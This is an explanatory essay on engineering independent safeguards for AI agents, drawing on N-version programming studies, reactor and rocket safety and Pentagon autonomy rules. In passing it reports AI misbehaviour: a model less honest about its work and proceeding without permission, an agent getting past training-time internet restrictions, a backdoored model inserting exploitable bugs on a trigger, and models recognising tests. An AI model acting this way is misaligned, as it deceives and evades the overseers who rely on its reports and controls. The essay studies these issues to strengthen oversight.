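Suppose 10% of situations are hard, and the builder and the checker each fail in half of those and never in the others. Each then fails 5% of the time overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.25%. But if their failures are independent within the hard situations, both fail in a quarter of them, so the true joint rate is 2.5%, ten times the prediction.

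The builder and checker in this example never communicate, and within a hard situation their failures are independent. If the checker's hard 10% of situations did not overlap with the builder's, no error would get past both. Ghanem cites theoretical work by Littlewood and Miller showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often in this way than they would if their failures were independent.

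Ghanem expects AI models with similar training to do worse at catching each other's errors. A model usually assigns a low probability of being wrong to the errors it tends to make, so a similar model is likely to miss them. He presents this as a hypothesis for software that AI builds, defends and tests, because researchers have measured simpler arrangements but not all three roles together.

### Twenty-seven programs, then forty-eight

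In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the versions making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who did not communicate with one another, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

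Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some of these critics had misdescribed it. There is now a close replication with AI agents in place of students, which is more useful than their dispute.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 trial cases and were then tested on a million random ones. At least two programs failed on 429 of those random cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

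The pooled comparison probably makes the programs look more independent than they were, because one very poor program raises the expected number of shared failures. Within each language, the gap between observed and expected shared failures was much wider. At least two of the 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 cases, compared with the three expected if the programs had failed independently.

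Writing programs in different languages often didn't stop them from failing together. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that covers three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points lie nearly in a line. A majority vote among the programs can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

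Voting still helped. The 17,296 possible groups of three averaged 131 failures per million cases, compared with 387 for a single program. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, though with models answering prompts instead of agents working on a project. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding solutions that failed three basic tests, the researchers found that 66% of pairs of the remaining solutions failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often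 than expected by chance, and 72% did so on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size.

A vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made little difference.

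Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed for the same reason. They used overall totals and ignored how values were arranged on a grid. So two safeguards may fail on different test cases and still have the same weakness.

### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

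Companies increasingly use one model to check another, so it matters whether models become more alike as they improve. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score based on

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

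The expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and a positive score means their mistakes overlap more than chance explains.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike.

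The researchers also had nine models grade, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct, though the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

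*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in larger collections. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A company that used each to check the other would have had almost no protection against those errors.

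The programming study found the opposite trend, with stronger models failing less like the others. Different measures may explain some of the conflict. Goel and Kim looked at which wrong answer a model chose, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a nearly correct program failed. In the programming study, the strongest models avoided some simple faults that weaker ones shared, such as writing programs too slow for large inputs. None of the three studies covers the most capable models of late 2026, so a company has to measure the pair of models it uses.

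### Salem's two breakers

Salem Unit 1 is a nuclear reactor in New Jersey. When its protection system detected a dangerous condition, it signalled two circuit breakers to open. Opening either breaker would cut the power holding the control rods out of the core, so the rods would drop in and stop the reaction.

On 25 February 1983, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the system sent the signal to open the two breakers, but neither opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to an account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

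In both breakers, a latch had jammed in the device that opened the breaker on an automatic signal. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual command worked, so the breakers themselves could still open. The second breaker offered no protection because it had the same device and the same poor maintenance.

The same thing had happened three days earlier. On 22 February, the operators shut the reactor down by hand at about the time of the automatic signal, and the investigation focused on why they had needed to. Control-room indications and computer data showed that the breakers had not responded, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* recounts that nobody realised this and the plant restarted. The NRC later fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine.

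A successful manual stop had hidden the failure of the automatic one. The same could happen with AI agents if a supervisor cancels a bad transfer and everyone treats the incident as closed. After any manual stop, somebody should check whether the automatic safeguards also responded and, if not, why.

### Facebook's unreachable tools

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected its own data centres from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the spare capacity of its backbone, the private network that links those centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that checked such commands for mistakes, but a bug stopped it from blocking this one.

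A precaution caused the next failure. Facebook's smaller sites answer requests for its internet addresses, and each was set to withdraw from service if it could not reach the data centres. That is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but this time the whole backbone was down, so all the sites withdrew together and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers.

Facebook's engineers then found that their normal remote access and their separate emergency access were also down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate failed too, because they depended on the address service that had just disappeared. They had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to modify.

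The company had practised for the loss of a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never for the loss of the backbone network. The drills helped it restart without overloading its electrical systems. But testing a plan that assumes a working network can't show how long recovery takes without one.

### What independence requires

"Different supplier" and "different team" are only rough guides to independence. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be separate in management, money and technical staff while licensing the same model. It is more useful to list what the safeguards depend on and check whether one fault could disable several of them. For the payment agent, the list might look like this:

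| Dependency | What independence requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The stop and its alarm work when the agent's usual supply fails | Cut that supply in a drill and send a stop |
| Network | Staff can reach the stop without the agent's network or address service | Disconnect both and time a stop |
| Credentials | The agent's logins can't change its monitor, limits or backups | Try to disable each one with those logins |
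| Data | The checker has a source of facts that the agent can't alter | Plant a false invoice in the agent's records |
| Model | The checker is no worse at catching the agent's errors than other errors | Compare its miss rates on both |
| Staff | Reviewers judge the case before seeing the AI's verdict, and different people maintain each safeguard | Plant errors, vary when reviewers see the verdict, and inspect maintenance records |

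Testers should run the destructive checks on a copy of the system. The credentials test matters especially for backups, because a backup gives no protection if the same credential can delete both the original and the backup, as was the case at PocketOS.

For the model row, Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio. Testers plant errors that the builder did not make, then divide the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates that the checker fails independently of the builder. In the earlier example, the checker would miss 5% of errors planted evenly across all situations but 50% of the builder's own, for a ratio of 10.

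The builder's own errors are hard to find because the ones that matter most are those the checker has missed. Testers therefore need tasks with known answers or another way to establish the truth. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of error and measuring again whenever either model changes. He also warns that an attacker who learns the test cases can prepare for them.

Some checkers are independent because they don't use a learned model. A rule that blocks a second payment for the same invoice number won't share the agent's misreading of an email. But it also won't catch a forged invoice with a new number, and if the company's written policy allows a harmful payment, every checker that applies the policy will approve it. Ghanem concludes that the weakness of such tools is limited coverage rather than dependence, and that a person still has to decide whether the specification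 is right.

Human reviewers aren't automatically independent of the machine either. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. He suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. He hypothesizes that this keeps their errors more separate from the machine's, but the idea has only indirect support so far.

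Tests can reveal a shared cause of failure, but they can't easily prove that none exists. If two channels fail together once in 10,000 demands, testers would have to run about 10,000 demands to expect a single joint failure. For systems that must be far more reliable than that, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A company that has found no shared cause should therefore still allow for one in its calculations.

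### Is a different safeguard worth the trouble?

Cost used to be the main objection to diversity in software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made the writing much cheaper, but they haven't removed the cost of testing and updating each version, or of working out which one is right when the versions disagree.

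Paying for a group of models may also gain little. In the programming study, the best pairing of two models produced fully correct solutions 97% of the time, while the stronger of the two did so 98% of the time alone. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest single model before paying for a group. But if the company can't tell which model is strongest, a vote gives some protection against choosing a bad one, as it did against the program with 10,469 failures.

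More safeguards also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of two channels halts the agent needlessly once a month. If either can halt it alone, the staff face two needless halts a month and may be tempted to switch one channel off. If both must agree, needless halts become rare, but a failure in either channel prevents a necessary stop. With the earlier failure rates, that happens about once in 50 demands. A common compromise is to halt the agent when two out of three channels agree. With 10% of failures shared, this fails to stop the agent about once in 800 demands, and all three channels depend on the same component to count the votes.

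Diversity can also leave the cause of a failure uncorrected. After Salem, an NRC task force recommended a second, different shutdown system for reactors of that make. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how this recommendation fit a failure that the task force had blamed on poor maintenance and management. A plant that neglects one set of breakers may neglect the second system too. A different mechanism would still have helped if it wore out in another way or at another time. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) addressed general management as well as the reliability of the shutdown equipment.

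Making a safeguard independent can weaken security, because an emergency login that works when everything else is down also gives attackers another way in. Facebook decided that its strict protections were worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable when delay mainly means more time offline. But when an agent is still sending payments, every minute the company is locked out costs money, so it has more reason to keep an emergency login. It can limit the danger by allowing that login only to stop the agent.

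## How much proof is needed when nobody can intervene?

When a safety plan relies on a person to stop a system, that person provides part of the protection. If the person can't act in time, other safeguards have to provide that part instead, and someone has to show before release that those safeguards can. This requires ex ante assurance, which is evidence gathered before a system is allowed to act that it will stay within acceptable limits.

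### The share of protection that operators supply

Process engineers calculate this share with layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a hazard by each safeguard's probability of failing to stop it. The method's handbook assumes that an operator with ten minutes to respond fails about one time in ten.

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years. The operators fail to stop it once in 10 times, and an automatic shutdown valve fails once in 100. The accident frequency is

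0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or one accident in 10,000 years.

Then the plant changes its process, and the pressure becomes dangerous within 30 seconds. The operators can't diagnose the problem that quickly, so their factor drops out of the calculation. The frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years, although the valve works as well as before. To restore the old figure, the valve would have to fail only once in 1,000 times. Adding a second automatic safeguard that fails once in 10 times would also restore it, as long as the safeguard shares no causes of failure with the valve. So would a change that made the hazard arise only once in a century.

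Software agents usually make errors much more often because they take so many actions. Suppose the payment agent makes 1,000 payments a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or one every ten days. If a clerk approves each payment and misses one error in 10, and an automatic check misses one in 100, a wrong payment gets through about once in 27 years, compared with about once in 2.7 years without the clerk. To match the plant's one accident in 10,000 years, the automatic check alone could miss only one error in 365,000. A company wouldn't need that level of reliability for small payments, but it might for an agent that controls the vessel.

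Published results for AI safeguards fall far short of these rates. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) cites a study in which checks on each step reduced an agent's harmful actions by 65% on average under attack. About a third still got through, so these checks did worse than the operator who fails one time in ten. The paper also cites a study in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may do better, and an attack is a harder test than a random fault. Still, a company that replaces its clerk with a second model should find out whether the model catches nine errors in ten.

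### What failure-free testing can establish

Testers can estimate a failure rate by running the system many times. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

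So 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Removing the operators from the plant therefore makes the valve's test ten times longer:

| Arrangement | Valve may fail | One accident in | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and valve | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | About 300 |
| Valve alone, unchanged | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years | About 300 |
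| Valve alone, improved | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 years | About 3,000 |

Testing the payment check that may miss only one error in 365,000 would take about 1.1 million trials, each containing a wrong payment.

Even a good safeguard can fail such a test. One that fails once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. If the testers see one failure and change nothing, they need a total of about 4,750 trials to support the same bound. If they fix the fault, they have a new version and should start the count again, because the fix may have broken something else. Rerunning only the failed case and keeping the other 2,999 results would not check for that.

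The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Paying the same invoice 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Ghanem cites a widely used benchmark that overstated a model's ability to find security flaws in code. The model scored 68% on a scale that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. When researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, its score fell to about 3%.

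### Rare conditions, new versions and systems that recognise a test

Suppose the payment agent always fails when a supplier changes banks on the last day of a month, and this affects one payment in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 payments has a 74% chance of including no such payment. The 3/*n* bound would correctly put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but at 1,000 payments a day the agent would still fail about once every ten days.

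Testers should create unusual conditions on purpose, but they can only create the ones they think of. To convert the results into an overall failure rate, they also need to know how often each condition occurs in use.

An attacker makes the average failure rate much less useful, because they will look for the one input in 10,000 that works and then send it every time. Ghanem cites a study in which, in about one case in six, renaming things in code changed GPT-4's judgement of whether the code was vulnerable. GPT-4 is an old model, but random trials would understate this kind of weakness in a new one too.

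Evidence about a system also stops applying when the system changes. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it does what people want. The company's head of safety systems said in an interview, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A customer who had run 3,000 clean trials on the older model could not have relied on that result for the newer one.

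A system that behaves differently under test is a harder problem. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, more trials don't help, because the 3/*n* bound describes only its behaviour in tests. Ghanem cites a preprint in which researchers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs when it saw a particular trigger. The behaviour survived later safety training, and tests without the trigger would not have revealed it, no matter how many were run.

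A system can behave differently in testing and in use without any such recognition. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The company saw this as support for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system gradually and learning from what goes wrong.

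David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for more than three years before resigning, considers that approach reactive. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his view that fixing problems only as they emerge practically guarantees failures, and that AI laboratories work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. Both positions can be right about different harms. Gradual release is a sensible way to learn about failures that a company can survive and reverse, and probably the only way to find some of them, but it is a bad way to learn about a failure that does irreversible damage the first time.

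### Proving a property instead of sampling it

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. Engineers write down a precise property and prove mathematically that a program has it for every possible input. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that the code meets its specification.

As Ghanem points out, the seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification only if the developers' assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the boot code are correct. It can't show that the specification itself is right.

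Nobody has a usable formal specification of "pays only genuine invoices", so nobody can prove that a language model satisfies it. Engineers can instead verify the program that holds the bank password. That program can be small and simple, and engineers could prove that it never pays a supplier who is not on the approved list. Koch discusses a similar case, an agent that buys supplies. Rules such as "only approved vendors" or "a person approves purchases above €5,000" are precise, and a program can check them before the agent acts. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended for such a check, so Koch assigns it to design, audits and human review.

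Proving a narrow property for all inputs and testing the agent's broader behaviour on a sample of them is often the most practical way to get strong evidence about a system that contains a language model. The proof does not cover a forged invoice from an approved supplier, so the company has to rely on the tests for that case, which are weaker evidence.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

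A developer uses a safety case to argue that all this evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that lays out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly emphasises that the argument should be defensible and tied to a context. Aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them.

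For the payment agent, the top claim might be that it will cause an unrecoverable loss of over €100,000 less than once a century. Supporting claims would cover how often the agent makes errors, how many of them the checks catch and how large a loss can grow before something halts it. A proof might support one of these claims, and 3,000 trials another. A case for a supervised agent could also claim that staff will stop it in time, with timed drills as evidence. If the window is too short for that, the claim must be removed, and a reviewer can see which of the remaining claims the case now depends on more.

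The best-known proposal for AI is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, days after the company paused training because an agent had got past its internet restrictions. It would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

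The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical measures for training, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and store agents' records so that nobody can alter them. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and block further progress if recognition crossed set thresholds. This tracking would at least address the problem that extra trials can't solve, although the thresholds are only as reliable as the method for detecting recognition.

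The procedures for challenging the argument may matter more. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, someone from another team would write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. A newly discovered weakness that undermined the argument would trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

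The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express notes. OpenAI's own practice has since gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. During training, when the company trusts the model least, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it has its strongest models try to break out of that isolation.

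thezvi, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, called the guidelines a good list and far ahead of current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks. This is a serious objection, because an argument that deals with every hazard on a list gives no protection against a hazard missing from it. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, attempts reveal how often the hazard arises, and a developer who records only successful violations will underestimate it.

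A safety case can also be a well-organised argument for a conclusion the company had already reached. The veto and the dissent help, but everyone who holds a veto in OpenAI's scheme works for OpenAI. Outside reviewers would need enough access to check the evidence, and someone would need to set the acceptable level of risk. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry accept limits and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

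### Rockets that decide to destroy themselves

In rocket launches, software has replaced a human stop under a regulator that sets a numerical requirement. A rocket that strays towards a populated area can kill people on the ground, so launch vehicles carry a flight termination system that destroys them or ends the flight. Traditionally, a range safety officer watched the tracking data and sent the command by radio. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that transmission delays left the officer only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. Under that pressure, an officer could destroy a rocket that posed no danger.

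An autonomous system moves the decision onto the rocket. UNOOSA (2019), the United Nations office for space affairs, published a description of the American version as an independent, self-contained unit. It has redundant processors and takes its position from redundant satellite and inertial sensors, so one faulty component should not cause a wrong decision. The software applies rules set by range safety officials. Bull and Lanzi, in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, explain that the parties agree the rules before the flight and that the system can replace the human officer or work alongside one. People still judge how much danger is acceptable, but they do so days or weeks earlier, when they have time to think.

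Falcon 9 first launched with an autonomous termination system on 19 February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. Mobility Engineering reports that launches from federal ranges would have to use such a system from 2025.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required each flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95% confidence level. That is one failure in 1,000, the same target as the improved valve. Destroying 3,000 rockets to check this would be impractical, so the rule called for analysis with a statistically valid model of the system. Engineers had to look for single points of failure (components whose failure alone disables the system) and "sneak circuits" (unintended electrical paths that can trigger or block a function even when every component works).

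The same edition applied the 0.999 requirement to the command control system, through which a person could order the destruction. So the equipment had to be extremely reliable even with an officer in charge. With automation, the rules and the software that applies them also need verification.

US rules now also scale the requirement to the possible harm. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in the Federal Register (2025) uses conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. When an operator relies on aborting the flight for safety and a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties outside controlled areas, the rocket needs a "highly reliable" safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. AI rules could do the same by requiring more evidence for an agent that can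 empty a company's account than for one that can only misfile an invoice.

The technology has also had trouble. On one SpaceX launch, the onboard system automatically issued a destruct command, but its performance still worried outside experts. Wayne Monteith, a former FAA official quoted in Aerospace America, could not think of a bigger issue for the company. Issuing the command is only one part of stopping a rocket, so a reliability estimate has to include every step until the danger is over.

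Reusing the software in a new setting also requires new evidence. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the agency must add crew safety requirements when it adopts software written for uncrewed rockets. Needlessly destroying a crewed rocket can kill people, not just cost money, so the rules must guard much more strongly against false alarms.

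This case is manageable partly because a termination system makes one kind of decision from a few physical measurements, and officials can draw the boundary on a map. An AI agent with access to a company's computers can do thousands of different things, and nobody has defined a comparable boundary for its actions.

### How the Pentagon tests and limits autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A commander may exercise that judgement in deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, rather than by approving each shot.

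The 2023 version of the Directive requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This is a stricter standard for "representative" testing than a random sample of conditions, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

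The Directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. These limits reduce how much testers have to prove. If a weapon will operate only for 20 minutes over open sea, they don't have to show that it would work for a week over a city.

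Unlike the launch rules, the Directive sets no numerical failure rate. It calls for systems robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, so officials must decide how much evidence is enough. Some supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks must be tested but are exempt from the senior review, even though their supervisors have the least time to intervene. The exemption has a rationale, since these weapons guard a limited place against an incoming threat, but the Patriot shoot-downs show that a defensive system can also kill friendly crews.

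According to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the Directive sets a requirement without supplying a mechanism to enforce it. Nothing in the system's design guarantees that the required judgement comes before the action is complete. The commentary also warns against checking actions one at a time, because an attack can consist of steps that each look harmless. Testing single steps has the same limitation, since 3,000 trials without a failure provide little evidence about a sequence of several hundred steps.

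### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem's framework for software security is an attempt to decide, action by action, how much autonomy the evidence can support. It uses five properties of an action:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
- **Time-criticality:** the ratio of the decision window to the review time.
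- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that is independent of the system taking the action, preferably one that doesn't rely on a learned model.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the inputs, or whether the action changes the models, data or checks that the protection depends on.

The criteria set the highest level of autonomy that an action may have:

| Highest level | Typical conditions | Example |
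|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Quick automatic undo, low consequence, strong independent check, little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Autonomy within advance limits | Reversible or strongly verifiable, and too urgent for review | Blocking a suspicious source, with automatic expiry |
| Approval of each action | Serious or hard to reverse, with time for informed review | Merging AI-written login code |
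| Advice only | Hard to verify, and either serious or open to attack | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |
| Always a human decision | Changes the rules, the limits or the models | Disabling a safeguard |

Under the framework, two versions of the same task can be at different levels. An AI system may run attacks on an isolated copy of a network within limits set in advance, but it needs a person's approval for each live target. It may cut off a live server by itself only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore the server.

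The criteria are useful mainly because they show what a company could change. If it can't gather enough evidence to justify an irreversible action, it may be able to make the action reversible, which is often cheaper than running another 3,000 trials. But Ghanem lets each organisation set its own thresholds for "low" and "high", so two companies could apply the framework to the same agent and reach opposite answers.

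The framework is also inconsistent about urgent, irreversible actions. Its assignment rule allows autonomy within limits set in advance when an action is reversible *or* strongly verifiable, but its definition of that level includes only reversible actions. Destroying a stray rocket is urgent and irreversible, yet officials can verify the rules for it in advance, so automating it would satisfy the assignment rule but not the definition. Ghanem limits his proposal to software security and acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment. However, software actions can also be irreversible, as happened at PocketOS.

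### Should some actions stay unavailable to machines?

Ghanem writes that actions that fall outside the advance limits and can't wait for approval are "simply not available to the machine". A business commentary on Mondaq similarly advises most companies to begin with simple agents whose mistakes they can repair. It argues that people can no longer follow the most complex agents well enough to intervene, and that the tools for supervising them are at least a year from being adequate.

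The case for withholding is strongest when a mistake would be severe and irreversible and waiting would do little harm. The payment agent is such a case, because staff can approve each transfer beforehand and a supplier will rarely notice the delay. An agent may act quickly even when nobody needs it to.

In other cases, refusing automation also harms people. A Modern War Institute article argues that slowing a military system to human speed gives the advantage to an enemy who won't do the same. It cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations and people stepped in at only a few points. Defenders who needed a meeting before isolating each computer would have fallen far behind. Automated systems can also do some defensive work unaided. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by the US research agency DARPA,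 which barred human help. The systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found.

Whether to automate depends on the harm done by missing a real attack and the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Suppose one security alert in 50 is real. A real intruder does $500,000 of damage in the ten minutes before a person responds, and isolating a healthy server by mistake costs $2,000. Over 50 alerts, waiting for a person costs $500,000 and immediate isolation costs $98,000, assuming it stops the intruder, so automation is better. But if each mistaken isolation costs $20,000, the total is $980,000 and waiting is cheaper. The break-even point is about $10,000 per mistaken isolation. If the healthy server runs equipment that keeps patients alive, a comparison in dollars may be the wrong basis for the decision.

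The layer-of-protection calculation counts only failures to act, so a developer who wants to replace a person also needs evidence about needless actions. For example, a system that isolates every server on every alert would never miss an intruder, but it would also isolate servers when there was no intrusion.

The argument from competition gives a reason to want a fast defence, but an enemy's speed is no evidence that a particular defence works. A fast system that misidentifies aircraft can make its own side less safe. The Modern War Institute's author would let systems collect data or move on their own, but he wants a person to authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm near civilians.

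The burden of proof could reasonably fall on whoever wants to automate an irreversible action, provided that those who refuse have to count the harm delay would cause. Automatically destroying a stray rocket meets this standard because waiting endangers people on the ground and the rules are narrow enough to verify. Letting an agent delete a production database without asking does not, because people almost never need a database deleted within nine seconds.

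## Can limits on speed and size give people time to act?

A company that can't prove its agent is safe or make its staff respond faster can still slow the agent down with a rate bound, an enforced limit on how much a system can do in a given time. The bound reduces the harm a faulty system does before somebody stops it, but it doesn't correct the faults.

### Working out a safe rate

Accumulating harm equals its rate multiplied by the total delay from the first harmful action until a stop takes effect, which gives the highest safe rate:

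highest safe rate = tolerable loss / total delay

In the record-deletion example, the total delay was 300 seconds, including 240 after the warning. If the company can tolerate losing 600 records, the limit is 600 / 300, or 2 deletions a second instead of 50. With the same warning and staff, it would then lose 600 records instead of 15,000.

Legitimate work slows down too. Deliberately clearing all 30,000 records takes ten minutes at 50 a second and more than four hours at 2 a second. The company can regain some of that speed by responding faster or by making a larger loss tolerable:

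| Total delay | Tolerable loss | Highest safe rate | Time to clear 30,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 600 records | 2 a second | 4 h 10 min |
| 100 s | 600 records | 6 a second | 1 h 23 min |
| 300 s | 3,000 records | 10 a second | 50 min |
| 1,200 s | 600 records | 1 every 2 seconds | 16 h 40 min |

The last row might describe a night shift with one person on call. A limit based on the daytime delay would be four times too high at night, so the company should base the limit on the longest delay it expects, or set a lower limit for the night.

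Slowing an agent can also delay the warning. At 50 deletions a second, the warning came after 3,000 deletions. If the monitor counts missing records, it will still trigger only at 3,000, which takes 25 minutes at the new rate of two a second. The agent deletes another 480 records during the 240 seconds the staff need to respond, so the company loses 3,480, nearly six times what it can tolerate. To keep the loss to 600, the company also has to lower the alarm threshold to 120 deletions.

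### Why the total needs a limit too

A rate limit only works if someone eventually stops the system. At 2 deletions a second, the whole table would be gone in just over four hours, but people took about 105 hours to cut off the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

An exposure cap limits how much a system can do before a person checks its work. The company could set the cap at 10,000 records, the number it can rebuild from paper files. At 2 records a second, the agent would reach the cap after 83 minutes. The rate bound would keep the loss to 600 records if the staff responded as planned, and the cap would keep it to 10,000 if nobody responded.

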